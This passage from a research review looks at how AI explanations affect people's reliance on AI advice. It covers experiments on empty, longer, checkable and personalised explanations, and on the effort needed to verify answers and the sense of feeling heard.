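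A larger experiment measured both how satisfying people found explanations and how much they learned from them. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best ages at which to claim US Social Security payments. After each practice case, one group received informative explanations, another received empty ones, and a third received none. People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the informative ones. But on a later test without explanations, the group that had received informative ones made smaller errors than the group that had received empty ones. The empty explanations led to no better results than having none.

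So people can benefit from an explanation's content even when their satisfaction doesn't reflect the benefit. Empty explanations also don't always raise trust. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which empty explanations did so only if people believed a human had written them, but also one by Pias and colleagues in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models, rather than people, read explanations of energy forecasts. Well-written explanations made the models more confident but not more accurate, and the mere presence of text accounted for the increase in confidence. This is weak evidence about people, but it is relevant wherever one AI system reviews another's reasons.

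### Longer explanations

Even an explanation with real content can raise confidence for the wrong reason. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and to estimate the probability that each model's answer was right. The researchers scored the estimates by how often a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

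In a second experiment, the length of the explanation varied from question to question. For some questions, people saw only the answer and a statement of confidence, about nine words together. For others, they also saw a short explanation or a long one, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Extra length made people more inclined to believe any answer, right or wrong, much as explanation B did in the invented example earlier.

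People also gave lower estimates of the model's chance of being right when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not answer more questions correctly themselves, because they rarely knew enough to replace an answer they doubted. When people chose a different answer from the model's in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

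### Competence and responsibility

An explanation may also change how people see their own role. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made an initial judgement, then saw an AI's classification and could change their answer. About half also saw how much features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time, and nobody received feedback. Over the twelve tasks, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

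Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Participants who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and those with stronger beliefs in its competence and responsibility followed wrong advice more often. When the researchers controlled for both beliefs, participants who saw the AI as more transparent followed wrong advice less often. They conclude that explanations can encourage scrutiny but also undermine it, because people who trust the AI's competence and feel less responsible have less reason to check its advice.

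This account is plausible, but the experiment gives it only limited support. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they measured perceived transparency, competence and responsibility in a survey after the task. Someone who had often deferred to the AI might have called it competent to justify deferring. Seeing explanations also correlated only weakly, at about 0.10, with believing the AI was competent, holding it responsible, and switching to wrong answers. In a sample of 200, correlations that small could easily arise by chance.

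### Advice without any explanation

Besides sending the boat east or west, the dispatcher can decide that she doesn't know enough, keep it in harbour and phone someone on the coast. Most experiments on explanations leave out this option. They also give people the AI's answer from the start, which has a large effect of its own.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers instructed to answer briefly. They chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

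In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

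The researchers also tried paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten cents for each wrong one. When reminded of this before every question, people with the AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, consulted the AI less, and gave more right answers. But people without the AI declined 41% under the same terms.

People may therefore already be confident, and have stopped considering "I don't know", by the time they read an explanation. Comparing advice with and without explanations cannot reveal this change, because it happens in both groups. For these film questions, the most useful explanation would have restored people's doubt, for instance by showing that the model had no information about the uniform.

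### When a shortcut is reasonable

It is still reasonable to rely on signs that usually accompany right answers, because nobody can examine every answer in full. Answering instead of saying "I don't know" can also be sensible. If a right answer earns ten cents and a wrong one loses ten, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Following an AI that is right 75% of the time would earn an average of five cents per question, while declining to answer earns nothing.

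Newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest of the film questions right, and participants may have assumed that the AI in the experiment was about as good. If so, the assumption cost them money. In the version with automatic advice, the average results imply a loss of about 39 cents over six questions with the AI and four cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

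How useful a sign is depends on how often it appears with right and wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and its explanations contain a quotation for 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. In 100 answers, 45 right ones and 10 wrong ones have a quotation, so an answer with a quotation is right 82% of the time, and an answer without one is right 67% of the time. Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone should follow the AI in both cases, so the quotation makes no difference. Someone who would be right 75% of the time alone, whether or not there is a quotation, should follow the AI only when there is one, which raises their accuracy to about 79%.

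The sign also has to work when the person needs help. In the quiz tournaments, confidence scores were informative within one agent's answers but not comparable across agents. When the agents disagreed, teams that went by confidence were right only slightly more than half the time.

People can make better use of signs of understanding when they can compare answers or learn how reliable the signs are. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted a language model's responses regardless of the type of explanation, but false explanations lowered their trust when they ranked several responses side by side. The quiz teams saw two agents' explanations together over several rounds. When the agents disagreed, the share of times teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. The teams may have been learning about the particular agents as well as about signs of a good explanation.

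A sign can also lose its value once systems learn to produce it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may have happened with length. Developers train language models on people's preferences, and people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so models may learn to write them whether or not the answer is right. In the example above, if a designer made the AI include a quotation every time, answers with quotations would be right only 75% of the time. A reader who had learned to expect 82% would then trust them too much.

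The same could happen to citations of evidence. Gor and colleagues recommend that designers build explanations around specific clues, but if every agent cites a clue, a citation no longer helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They would have to judge whether the clue supports the answer.

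## When people can check an explanation against the facts of the case

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the way through a large maze can take minutes and many dead ends, but if someone draws a path to the exit, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve individual decisions only when they make the AI's answer easier to check.

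Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. Their standard is complementarity, which for them means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They judged that five of the explanations let people verify the answer, and all five led to complementarity. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three appeared to, but people also achieved complementarity when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

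The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public. Someone who knows that an explanation failed may be quicker to call it uncheckable.

Two of the three ambiguous results come from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In many earlier studies, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so an explanation could raise scores just by making people agree with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues used tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, including judging whether reviews were positive and answering logic questions. Showing explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations, even those written by humans, made people more likely to agree with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong.

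### A maze and a film review

Fok and Weld contrast the maze with a film review that an AI has to classify as positive or negative. The reviewer praises the special effects and the theme and finds the story acceptable, but calls the film terrible overall. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted phrases are in the review and may be exactly what led to the label, but they don't show whether the praise outweighs the rest. To find out, someone has to read the whole review, which is the job the AI was meant to help with.

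Highlighting works much better for other questions. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the person can confirm the answer by reading that sentence.

To show how much a checkable explanation could add, Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. People accept its right answers and work out the rest themselves. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's, their joint accuracy is

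a + (1 − a)h

Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with the classifier's help, and someone right 50% of the time would reach 55%. Without a way to check, neither should rely on such a poor classifier. The gain is larger with a better AI. If the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time, together they would reach 96%. This assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others, which is often optimistic.

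"Dense fog ahead" falls between the maze and the review in how easily people can check it. The dispatcher can confirm the fog by phoning the coast, but the recommendation to go west depends on comparing two arrival times. Fok and Weld discuss a similar case in which an AI must identify the closest of three maze exits. They predict that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would help, but that showing the path to only one would not help much, since another exit might be closer. By the same reasoning, the dispatcher needs the estimated times for both routes and the speeds used to calculate them.

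Finding a flaw in an explanation is also less useful than confirming an answer. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the person knows that the route is wrong, but not which exit is right. An AI that gives a bad reason may still have the correct answer, and the person has to solve the problem themselves to find out.

Some answers, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, depend on the future, so people cannot check them when they decide. Fok and Weld think such cases expose a fault in the usual definition of appropriate reliance as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose an AI gives a loan officer the same advice about two applicants with identical records, and she follows it both times, but one applicant repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, she relied on the AI once appropriately and once inappropriately, although she could not have told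 the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person, which is the rule in Liao's model of choice described earlier.

Their objection is fair for a single decision, but over many decisions, hit rates and over-reliance still show whether a person has any information to tell right advice from wrong. If she has none, she will accept both at about the same rate.

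Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A valid path out of the maze is just as useful even if the AI found it by luck and gave a made-up account of its method. Faithfulness matters more for predicting how the system will behave in new conditions.

### When checking is worth the effort

People often don't check the AI's recommendations even when they could. In the Australian experiments described earlier, they accepted many recommendations whose mistakes were visible on the screen, such as a missing rain symbol. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain such behaviour as a choice between following the AI, checking its answer and doing the task alone. People weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, often without realising it.

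A simple version of the choice between checking and following fits in one line. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the cost of a check, and *g* what a person gains by catching a mistake. Checking is worthwhile if

c < (1 − a)g

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person has to make five checks on average to catch one mistake, so checking is worthwhile only if each check takes less than a fifth of the effort that catching a mistake is worth. An explanation can encourage checking by making each check easier. Highlights in a film review barely help, because the reader still has to read the review. A line showing the route through a large maze saves a lot of effort, but it saves little in a small maze, which anyone can solve quickly.

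Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance, and participants chose the right exit more often.

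The second experiment gave some people the same path in words ("left, up, right, up" and so on). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. They could have found the mistakes by following the written directions square by square, but this took too much effort, so an explanation that people can check doesn't always help them.

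The third experiment made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the rest of its path blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though each saw only a few. In the fourth experiment, 114 people received a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents, which is consistent with a larger *g* making checking worthwhile. The last experiment measured how much money explanations were worth to people. People valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

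These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. The path always revealed whether the suggestion was right, whereas a planning aid could display fog that lifted hours ago. Software could also do the checking itself, since a program that can turn the line blue at a wall has already detected that the path is invalid and should look for another one. Human checks are most valuable when the person has information the software lacks, such as that the captain has never sailed the western route, and those checks are rarely as easy as following a line.

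Designers can also make it harder to follow the AI without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such measures, which they call cognitive forcing, such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Participants had to identify the source of carbohydrates in a meal and choose a replacement. Forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But when the AI was wrong, people without AI still did better than people with either forcing or ordinary explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people follow correct advice less often.

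### Sources, and explanations that contradict themselves

Language models often give an explanation with reasons to believe an answer, along with links to web pages where a reader can check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links in an experiment with 308 people.

Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each response included an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

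| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Decisions right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The last three columns are calculated from the averages Kim and colleagues reported, so the sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) values are approximate. Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers seem more believable than its right ones.

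Explanations mainly made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, so they improved people's judgement with little change in bias. When a response already had links, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers, but it also raised agreement with wrong ones, from 68.2% to 76.9%. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, adding the explanation would lead to more right decisions once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, but only because people would agree with it more.

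Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still gave the wrong answer most of the time, but they were right more often than those who saw links and didn't click (37.0% compared with 24.2%). People who click may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

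Readers can also check whether an explanation contradicts itself. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

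The researchers did not vary the contradictions deliberately, and three questions are too few to rule out other differences between the questions. But more than two thirds of people accepted the wrong answer even though the check required only simple arithmetic and no outside information.

### More reliance is not always better reliance

An explanation won't necessarily help people use the facts they have. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a rating from an AI, and half also saw explanations for the ratings. Three of the AI's ratings were accurate, and three were 40% too low.

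Explanations had little effect when the AI's ratings were accurate, but when the ratings were too low, people who saw explanations stayed closer to the AI's ratings. Participants could check the explanations against the CVs, but a CV doesn't settle how suitable someone is the way a wall settles whether a path is valid. An explanation can therefore make a bad rating more convincing without giving people a clear way to refute it.

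Other studies measure only how often people choose the AI. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with help from an AI. One group saw no explanations, and another saw how important each feature of the house was to the prediction. A third group saw ordinary counterfactuals, which might give a single floor area, such as 120 square metres, that would have changed the prediction. The fourth saw interval counterfactuals, which might give a range, such as 115 to 140 square metres.

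People who saw intervals made estimates closer to the true prices than people who saw no explanations. The differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior to the other types. No explanation made people significantly better at predicting what price the AI would give for a new house.

In the last part of the study, participants decided for each house whether to use the AI's prediction or their own estimate. When they could see all ten features of the house, people in the interval group chose the AI more often than people who had seen no explanations. This difference disappeared when three features were hidden.

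That fits the idea that people need to be able to compare an explanation with the facts. But people in every group chose the AI more than half the time when features were hidden, perhaps because they felt less able to estimate the price themselves. The explanations may have made no difference because missing information was already a strong reason to use the AI.

Röber and colleagues treat choosing the AI as a sign of trust, but it measures reliance and doesn't show whether people chose the AI for the right houses. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI more often probably improved accuracy on average. Always choosing the AI would have done that too, even if nobody understood an explanation.

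### Puzzles in pictures and arguments in words

The same kind of explanation can also work for one task but not another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from language models on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admissions test.

In each visual puzzle, students had to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

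In a second study, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, each attempted ten puzzles. One group had no AI. The other four saw an AI's answers, either alone or with further information. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Students without an AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, while the groups with an AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another.

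Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. Students who saw explanations from a language model corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, while students who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer corrected 37.5%. Each group had 20 students who each saw four wrong answers, so these rates correspond to about 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The test across all four groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the explanations and a neural network trained on such puzzles for the probabilities. Some of the difference in recovery could therefore come from differences in the mistakes the systems made.

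For the LSAT questions, 80 students in four groups saw answers from ChatGPT-5, again with six right and four wrong.

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

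Only students who saw the AI's own explanations did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which is what an explanation should help people do.

The evidence is stronger for accuracy than for recovery. Cohen and colleagues report pairwise tests showing that the model's explanations led to higher accuracy than each of the other kinds of support, but they report no such tests for recovery. They also print identical test statistics for the two measures, so one set is probably wrong. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

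The verification account plausibly explains why the results differed between the two tasks. A student can check an explanation of a written argument against the argument line by line, but someone checking a verbal explanation of a visual pattern has to translate it back into shapes. However, the AI systems, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities also differed between the studies, so Cohen and colleagues cannot tell which difference mattered. They found that no kind of support worked best on both tasks.

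The LSAT results also complicate Fok and Weld's table. The experts' explanations came from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and Fok and Weld had judged that the explanations of logic questions in that experiment did not let people verify answers. In the new study, students who saw the experts' explanations were no more accurate than the AI, but students who saw the model's explanations of the same questions were more accurate than the AI. So whether people can check an answer depends on how the explanation is written as well as on the task.

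### Which formats people prefer, and which help them find errors

Even when two explanations lead to the same answer, one may be easier to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. GPT-5 produced all six versions for each of 27 problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The researchers used only problems where every version reached the right answer, then inserted a single error into some of them.

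Fifty people looked for errors in the six formats, and also stated which format they preferred overall. Five of them saw no difference.

| Format | People who preferred it | False alarms in sound reasoning | Located the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Simple step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
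| A plan, then the steps | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by the steps, was one of the worst for finding errors. People located only 57.1% of the errors in it and reported errors in 19.2% of the sound versions. With simple step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5% of the errors and had the fewest false alarms. They also found this format the easiest to understand and were the most willing to rely on it.

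A plan adds text that people have to compare with the steps, although it may look helpful because it makes the reasoning seem organised. People thought a series of smaller problems was the best format for pinpointing errors. They located most of the errors with it, but they also raised the most false alarms, which would lead them to reject good advice.

These percentages are rough because each person looked for errors in each format only once. The difference between 7.7% and 19.2% is only a few judgements, and the researchers report no significance tests for it. Thirteen people against eleven is also hardly a clear preference. The results do show that asking people which format they like is a poor way to find out which one helps them catch mistakes.

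### Why the average effect is small

Averaged over many experiments, explanations add very little to an AI's answers. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people made the right decision in tasks such as classifying images or predicting someone's income.

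People who had an AI with explanations did better than people without any AI by 0.52 standard deviations, and better than people who saw only the AI's answers by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The second difference would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) also found a small benefit over an AI's answers alone, but it was not statistically significant.

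Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using signs such as a poor description of how researchers assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, and the confidence interval included zero.

Haag also compared types of explanation. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed how much each feature counted, 0.07 for those that gave similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The differences were not significant. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, and that type alone does not predict it well.

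The analysis did not classify explanations by whether people could use them to check the answer. The type of explanation is a poor guide to this, because highlighted text can settle where Einstein was born but not whether a mixed film review is positive. An average could therefore hide a large difference between explanations that people can check and those they can't. For example, if one study in ten used a checkable explanation with an effect of 0.9, and explanations in the other nine had no effect, the average would be 0.09.

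Most of the studies that Haag combined show little sign of such a difference. After Haag removed five unusual results, the average effect was 0.10, and the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%, so most of the explanations seem to have had similarly small effects.

This may be because few of them let people check the answer. Four of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table used written rationales, which are not among the three types that Haag included. The meta-analysis is good evidence that common explanations of an AI's predictions add little, but it doesn't test the kinds of explanation that Fok and Weld expect to work.

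Haag's analysis also measured only how often people decided correctly, which can rise along with over-reliance, as it did with explanation B in the earlier invented example. To test the verification account properly, a meta-analysis would need each study's rates of accepting right and wrong advice. It would also need someone who had not seen the results to rate how easily people could check the explanations.

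## Explanations fitted to the person's own circumstances

Suppose the captain consults the planning aid himself, and it has two facts about him on file: he has never sailed the western route, and he cycles at weekends. The aid could use his inexperience in its decision. If it assumed that newcomers make 8 knots on the western route instead of 12, it would calculate a 2:30 p.m. arrival by that route, half an hour later than through the fog, and recommend going east. It could use his cycling in its explanation, by comparing fog to a headwind, but this would not change the arrival times or the recommendation.

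Either message could make the captain feel that the aid understands his situation, but the advice can improve only if the aid uses a relevant personal fact in the decision. The language models described earlier used a personal fact when they tailored their answers to a user's politics, but knowing someone's politics doesn't help a model judge a county board's vote. The comparison with a headwind could still help the captain judge the advice if it made clearer what he should check.

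### What patients fear an AI will overlook

Some people turn down an AI's help because they expect it to ignore what is unique about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge call this concern uniqueness neglect in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In their experiments, people were less likely to use health care from an AI than comparable care from a human, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the reverse. The resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique.

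It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when people were considering care for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. In a passage quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers suggest that personalised medicine reassures people that the care fits their own characteristics.

These results are good evidence that people want a medical AI to take their circumstances into account. But a description was enough to reassure them, and a hospital could also describe a system as personalised if it used only a patient's age and sex. To judge whether the reassurance is deserved, a patient would need to know which facts the system used and whether it lacked any that mattered.

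People paid less attention to differences in performance when one of the providers was an AI, so their preference for a clearly better provider was weaker if it was automated. This is more worrying than refusing an AI that is exactly as accurate as a doctor, which does not lead to worse care, because it could lead to under-reliance. But Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) stress in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that people's reluctance to use AI is not absolute. In one of their studies, people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81% to 87%) and price ($20 to $60). Whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second. Accuracy would probably have mattered more if it had varied by more than six percentage points.

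Later surveys also find that people object most to an AI that decides alone. In *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, a national survey experiment in China (2026), people's willingness to see a family doctor changed little when AI played a small part but fell sharply when it became the main decision-maker. According to *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025), people think a personalised diagnosis is less likely when an AI decides independently. They also think it is less likely when the AI costs more. Cost has no obvious connection with personalisation, so some of them may be using "personalised" to mean "good".

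### Feeling heard by an AI

People can also feel understood by an AI that makes no decision about them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives and then showed them a reply. Either an AI or an untrained person had written the reply, and the researchers separately varied which of the two they named as the author. They define feeling heard as feeling understood, validated and valued.

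People felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones, but less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out, according to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, an article from the researchers' business school. People who felt more positively about AI reacted less to a reply being labelled as AI.

Newer studies agree that people rate AI-written replies highly, but disagree about how labelling a reply as human or AI affects its rating. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people, using only AI-written replies. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feelings and care.

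By contrast, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found little evidence of a penalty for the AI label. In the first of their two experiments, 641 people rated advice to a friend who might be facing a breakup. AI-written advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label, a difference that did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Participants may have paid little attention to the label, since the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 for failing to recall their instructions correctly. The raters were also judging advice to somebody else, whereas Yin, Jia and Wakslak's participants read about their own troubles.

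People may also prefer a human even if the AI's replies make them feel better. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether a human or an AI would reply, and labelled the replies truthfully. In the first three studies, people chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, but they rated the replies higher when they chose the AI. In the second study, the AI's replies scored 0.84 points higher on a seven-point scale of how heard people felt. The gap shrank to 0.21 points in the third study, which used human replies selected for their quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders.

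Feeling heard is weak evidence that advice is good. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that people think a chatbot understands them when it remembers relevant details they have shared. But a chatbot can repeat a detail without using it well. These studies also measure how the reply affects the reader. Wenger and colleagues, for instance, measured feeling heard by asking whether people felt comforted, cared for and validated, and a reply that gives bad advice can produce all of these feelings.

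The AI label can lower trust in advice as well as the sense of being heard. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same medical advice about 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when they thought an AI had written it. A label naming both a human and an AI lowered the ratings just as much. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Longoni and colleagues that resistance disappears when AI supports a doctor, though rating a text is different from deciding whether to accept care. A label also doesn't always affect what people believe. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans found policy messages equally persuasive with either label.

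### A flood budget and four assistants

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested the effect of an assistant using personal facts only in its wording. The researchers asked 407 people in the UK for their field of work or study and their hobbies. Participants then read about Harborview, a fictional city planning to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

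They then chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.4. It gave everyone the same prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks, but it did not openly disagree with the experts or recommend a decision. Afterwards, participants decided again and updated their confidence.

Yazan and colleagues varied two features of the assistant, which gave four versions. Half of the participants saw explanations that mentioned their background and used analogies and terms from it. They call this contextualisation, but in this report's terms the explanations were tailored rather than contextual, because the background supplied no reasons. Separately, half of the participants had a warm assistant, which praised their questions and added emojis, and the other half had a neutral one.

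| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approved at first, then rejected | Trust in the assistant's honesty (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no background | 11.5 points | 60.3% | 5.09 |
| Neutral, with background | 4.4 points | 54.2% | 4.80 |
| Warm, no background | 4.0 points | 57.5% | 4.87 |
| Warm, with background | 8.2 points | 56.4% | 4.79 |

Mentioning people's backgrounds did not raise trust. The small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance, as could those on a separate scale of how comfortable people felt relying on the assistant. Mentioning backgrounds made the neutral assistant's arguments less persuasive, with confidence falling by 7.6 points less after adjustment for participants' characteristics. It had no significant effect on how persuasive the warm assistant was.

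This loss of persuasiveness needs confirmation from another experiment. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 points, and the effect of mentioning people's backgrounds, averaged over both tones, was 1.7 points and not significant. The study gives stronger grounds for doubting that tailoring reliably makes an assistant more convincing.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested:

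- **Competence:** People judging a flood budget want accuracy, and the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent. The trust scale can't settle this, because its questions about "competent trust" asked whether the assistant was honest, unbiased and of integrity.
- **Suspicion:** Praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade.
- **Dilution:** Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words said nothing about the budget. Irrelevant detail can weaken the effect of relevant information. But tailoring added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers, where it did no harm, so length alone cannot explain the pattern.
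- **Mismatch:** Personal references may have fitted a friendly assistant and seemed out of place from a neutral one.

Participants' decisions varied much less between assistants than their confidence did. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 166 rejected it after the chat, and the share was between 54% and 60% with every assistant. Only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected it approved it afterwards. The researchers suggest that a difference of a few points in confidence may be too small to change a yes-or-no decision. They also point out that a wrong decision had no consequences for participants, and that the arguments themselves never changed.

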